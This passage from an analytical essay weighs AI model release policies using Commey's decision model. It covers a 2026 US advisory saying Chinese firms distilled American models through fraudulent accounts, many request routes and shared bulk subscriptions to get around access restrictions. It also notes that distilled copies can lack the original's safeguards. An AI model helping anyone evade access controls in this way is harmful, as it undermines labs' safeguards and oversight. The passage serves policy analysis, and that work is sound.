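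The laboratory's interests complicate these decisions. Commey points out that controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the laboratory may restrict a model for longer than is good for society. A laboratory that gains from making its model an industry standard is biased towards lifting restrictions too soon, particularly if the harm from misuse falls on others.

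### Distillation as a route to a substitute

Adversaries can get some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anyone who can ask the stronger model enough questions can do this, however well its owner guards the weights.

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had sent requests through many routes to get around restrictions, and had bought subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies also said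 the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Four of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, didn't immediately respond to ABC News.

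The two governments disagree less about the technique than these statements suggest. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the American advisory accepts distillation as legitimate and useful in research. The dispute is mainly about whether the companies got their access dishonestly. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had said in February that Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those figures come from a competitor, but there is other evidence that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

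In Commey's model, distillation adds to s, the adversaries' rate. Suppose s is 0.95 a year with distillation and 0.50 without it. Stopping distillation completely would lengthen the adversaries' average wait from 12.6 months to two years, and raise the defenders' chance in the first illustration from 52 to 57 percent. The improvement is small because a six-month window often closes before the defenders finish, whatever the adversaries do.

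A distilled copy may also be too weak to count as a substitute. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes an April White House memorandum arguing that such copies don't match the original's full abilities but can lack its safeguards. Commey's model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but a copy might be good enough to find flaws in software and still be too weak to carry out a long attack.

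Tighter access limits make distillation harder, because 24,000 fake accounts are easier to hide among millions of customers than among 200 vetted organizations. They also shut out more defenders, so a laboratory that lowers s this way may also lower λ_D.

The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, both groups could download the same model on the same day. The effect of a release then depends on which group can use the model first. Commey tested this by adding a delay between release and effective use, and found that immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Small defenders may well be slower. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3, so most hospitals could not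 run it.

### Why the model can't settle how to treat ruin

The main gap in Commey's model is that it takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input. The user has to decide how large the irreversible loss from release is, and that choice determines the ranking. With the starting values, the assumed loss is 0.38 units and safeguarded open weights beat controlled access by about 0.35, so raising the loss above 0.73 reverses their order. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1,000-unit catastrophe would add 1 unit to the loss and reverse the order, while the same chance of a 100-unit catastrophe would add only 0.1 and leave the order unchanged. Nobody knows which figure is closer for an AI model that could help to design a pathogen.

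The discount rate makes the problem worse. At 0.35 a year, everything after the first ten years gets only 3 percent of the total weight. If a catastrophe permanently ended all the benefits of AI in the tenth year, the model would record a loss of 3 percent of their value, unless the user had added the rest by hand. Commey kept this rate fixed in all 2,048 combinations. It may suit decisions about software flaws, which people can repair within a few years, but it gives almost no weight to the permanence that distinguishes ruin from other losses.

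The model also ranks policies by their average result, so a large enough everyday benefit can outweigh any finite chance of ruin. Someone who shares Taleb's view would instead first set a limit on that chance, as Geman and colleagues do for an investor's worst losses. They would then use the model only to choose among the policies within that limit.
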